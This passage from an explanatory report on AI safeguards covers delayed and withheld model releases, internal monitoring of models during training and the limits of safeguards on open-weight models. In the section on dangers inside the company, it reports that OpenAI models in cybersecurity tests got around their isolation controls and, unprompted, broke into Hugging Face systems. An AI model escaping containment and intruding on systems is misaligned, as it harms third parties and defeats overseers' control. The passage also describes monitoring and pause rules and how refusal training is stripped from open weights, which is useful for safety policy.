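A developer can also delay giving outside users access to a model until its safeguards are ready. Glasswing was partly a delay of this kind. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and it released Fable 5 about two months later.

Governments can also ask for a delay. In June 2026, US officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI was still fixing weaknesses that UK AISI had reported, and attackers could have searched for them if the model had already been public.

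On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development.

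Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company confirmed the "Critical" rating in September and released Astra with stronger safeguards. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that it also delayed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

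By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that a delay would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. One compromise would be to sell products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without giving everyone access to the underlying model.

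#### Dangers inside the company

Withholding a model stops the public from jailbreaking it, but a model can cause harm without a jailbreak. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full cyber risk.

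Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed on the basic point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

A developer has far more control over its own staff and computers than over millions of customers. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its models during training and testing with tools, and automated investigators examine anything the detectors flag. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate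 stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

These controls make withholding a more credible safeguard, but outsiders must rely largely on the company's account of them. A decision to withhold is also easy to reverse when a competitor releases something similar. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Both companies cite delays they have already accepted. Those delays are some evidence against that fear, but they can't show what the companies would do under greater financial pressure.

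### Open weights

Most of these measures work because the model runs on the developer's computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run their own copies, and the developer can't monitor those copies or take them back.

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | A user can cheaply train it away |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | They run only if the user chooses to run them |
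| Verified access | Anyone can download the model |
| Withheld release | It has ended, and the developer can't recall the copies |
| Unlearning | A user can usually reverse it with a little retraining |
| Data filtering | It remains until someone supplies the missing knowledge |

Developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that people have already downloaded. Only filtering the training data offers lasting protection, and it works poorly for hacking skills. The developer of an open-weight model with strong hacking skills therefore has no good way to limit them after release.

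Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve, since an attacker can download a comparable model instead. The period in which the safeguard makes a difference is roughly

useful period = date a comparable open-weight model appears − date the hosted model becomes available

O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. More recently, GLM-5.3 was strong at building attacks by late September 2026, between five and six months after Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic had offered Mythos-level abilities to the general public only since June, so the safeguards on Fable 5 had been guarding those abilities for less than four months. The safeguards remain useful against the hardest attacks if GLM-5.3 is still well behind on those.

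Developers expect such gaps to close. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay concentrated in a few companies. Elsewhere it calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage before strong offensive tools become widely available.

Restricting hosted models for even a few months can have permanent results in cybersecurity, which may justify the burden on legitimate users. If defenders repair a flaw during that time and hospitals install the update, a later open-weight model can't exploit that flaw in their systems. The value of the delay depends on how many repairs people make, so a programme that shuts out the maintainers of vulnerable software wastes part of the delay. In biology, where fewer such repairs exist, a delay mainly gives governments time to prepare.

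Developers can also try to lengthen the period. Distillation can copy a strong model's abilities as well as limit them, and Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers. Such copies could be released without safeguards, so Fable 5 has a classifier for distillation. The classifier may slow this route to a comparable model, but it doesn't affect developers who reach the same abilities through their own research.

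Developers of open-weight models could slow the spread of dangerous biological knowledge by filtering their own training data. Filtering would take little computing power, and every copy of the model would keep the protection. But an attacker can choose among all the models available for download, so a single capable model from a developer that didn't filter would undo much of the benefit.
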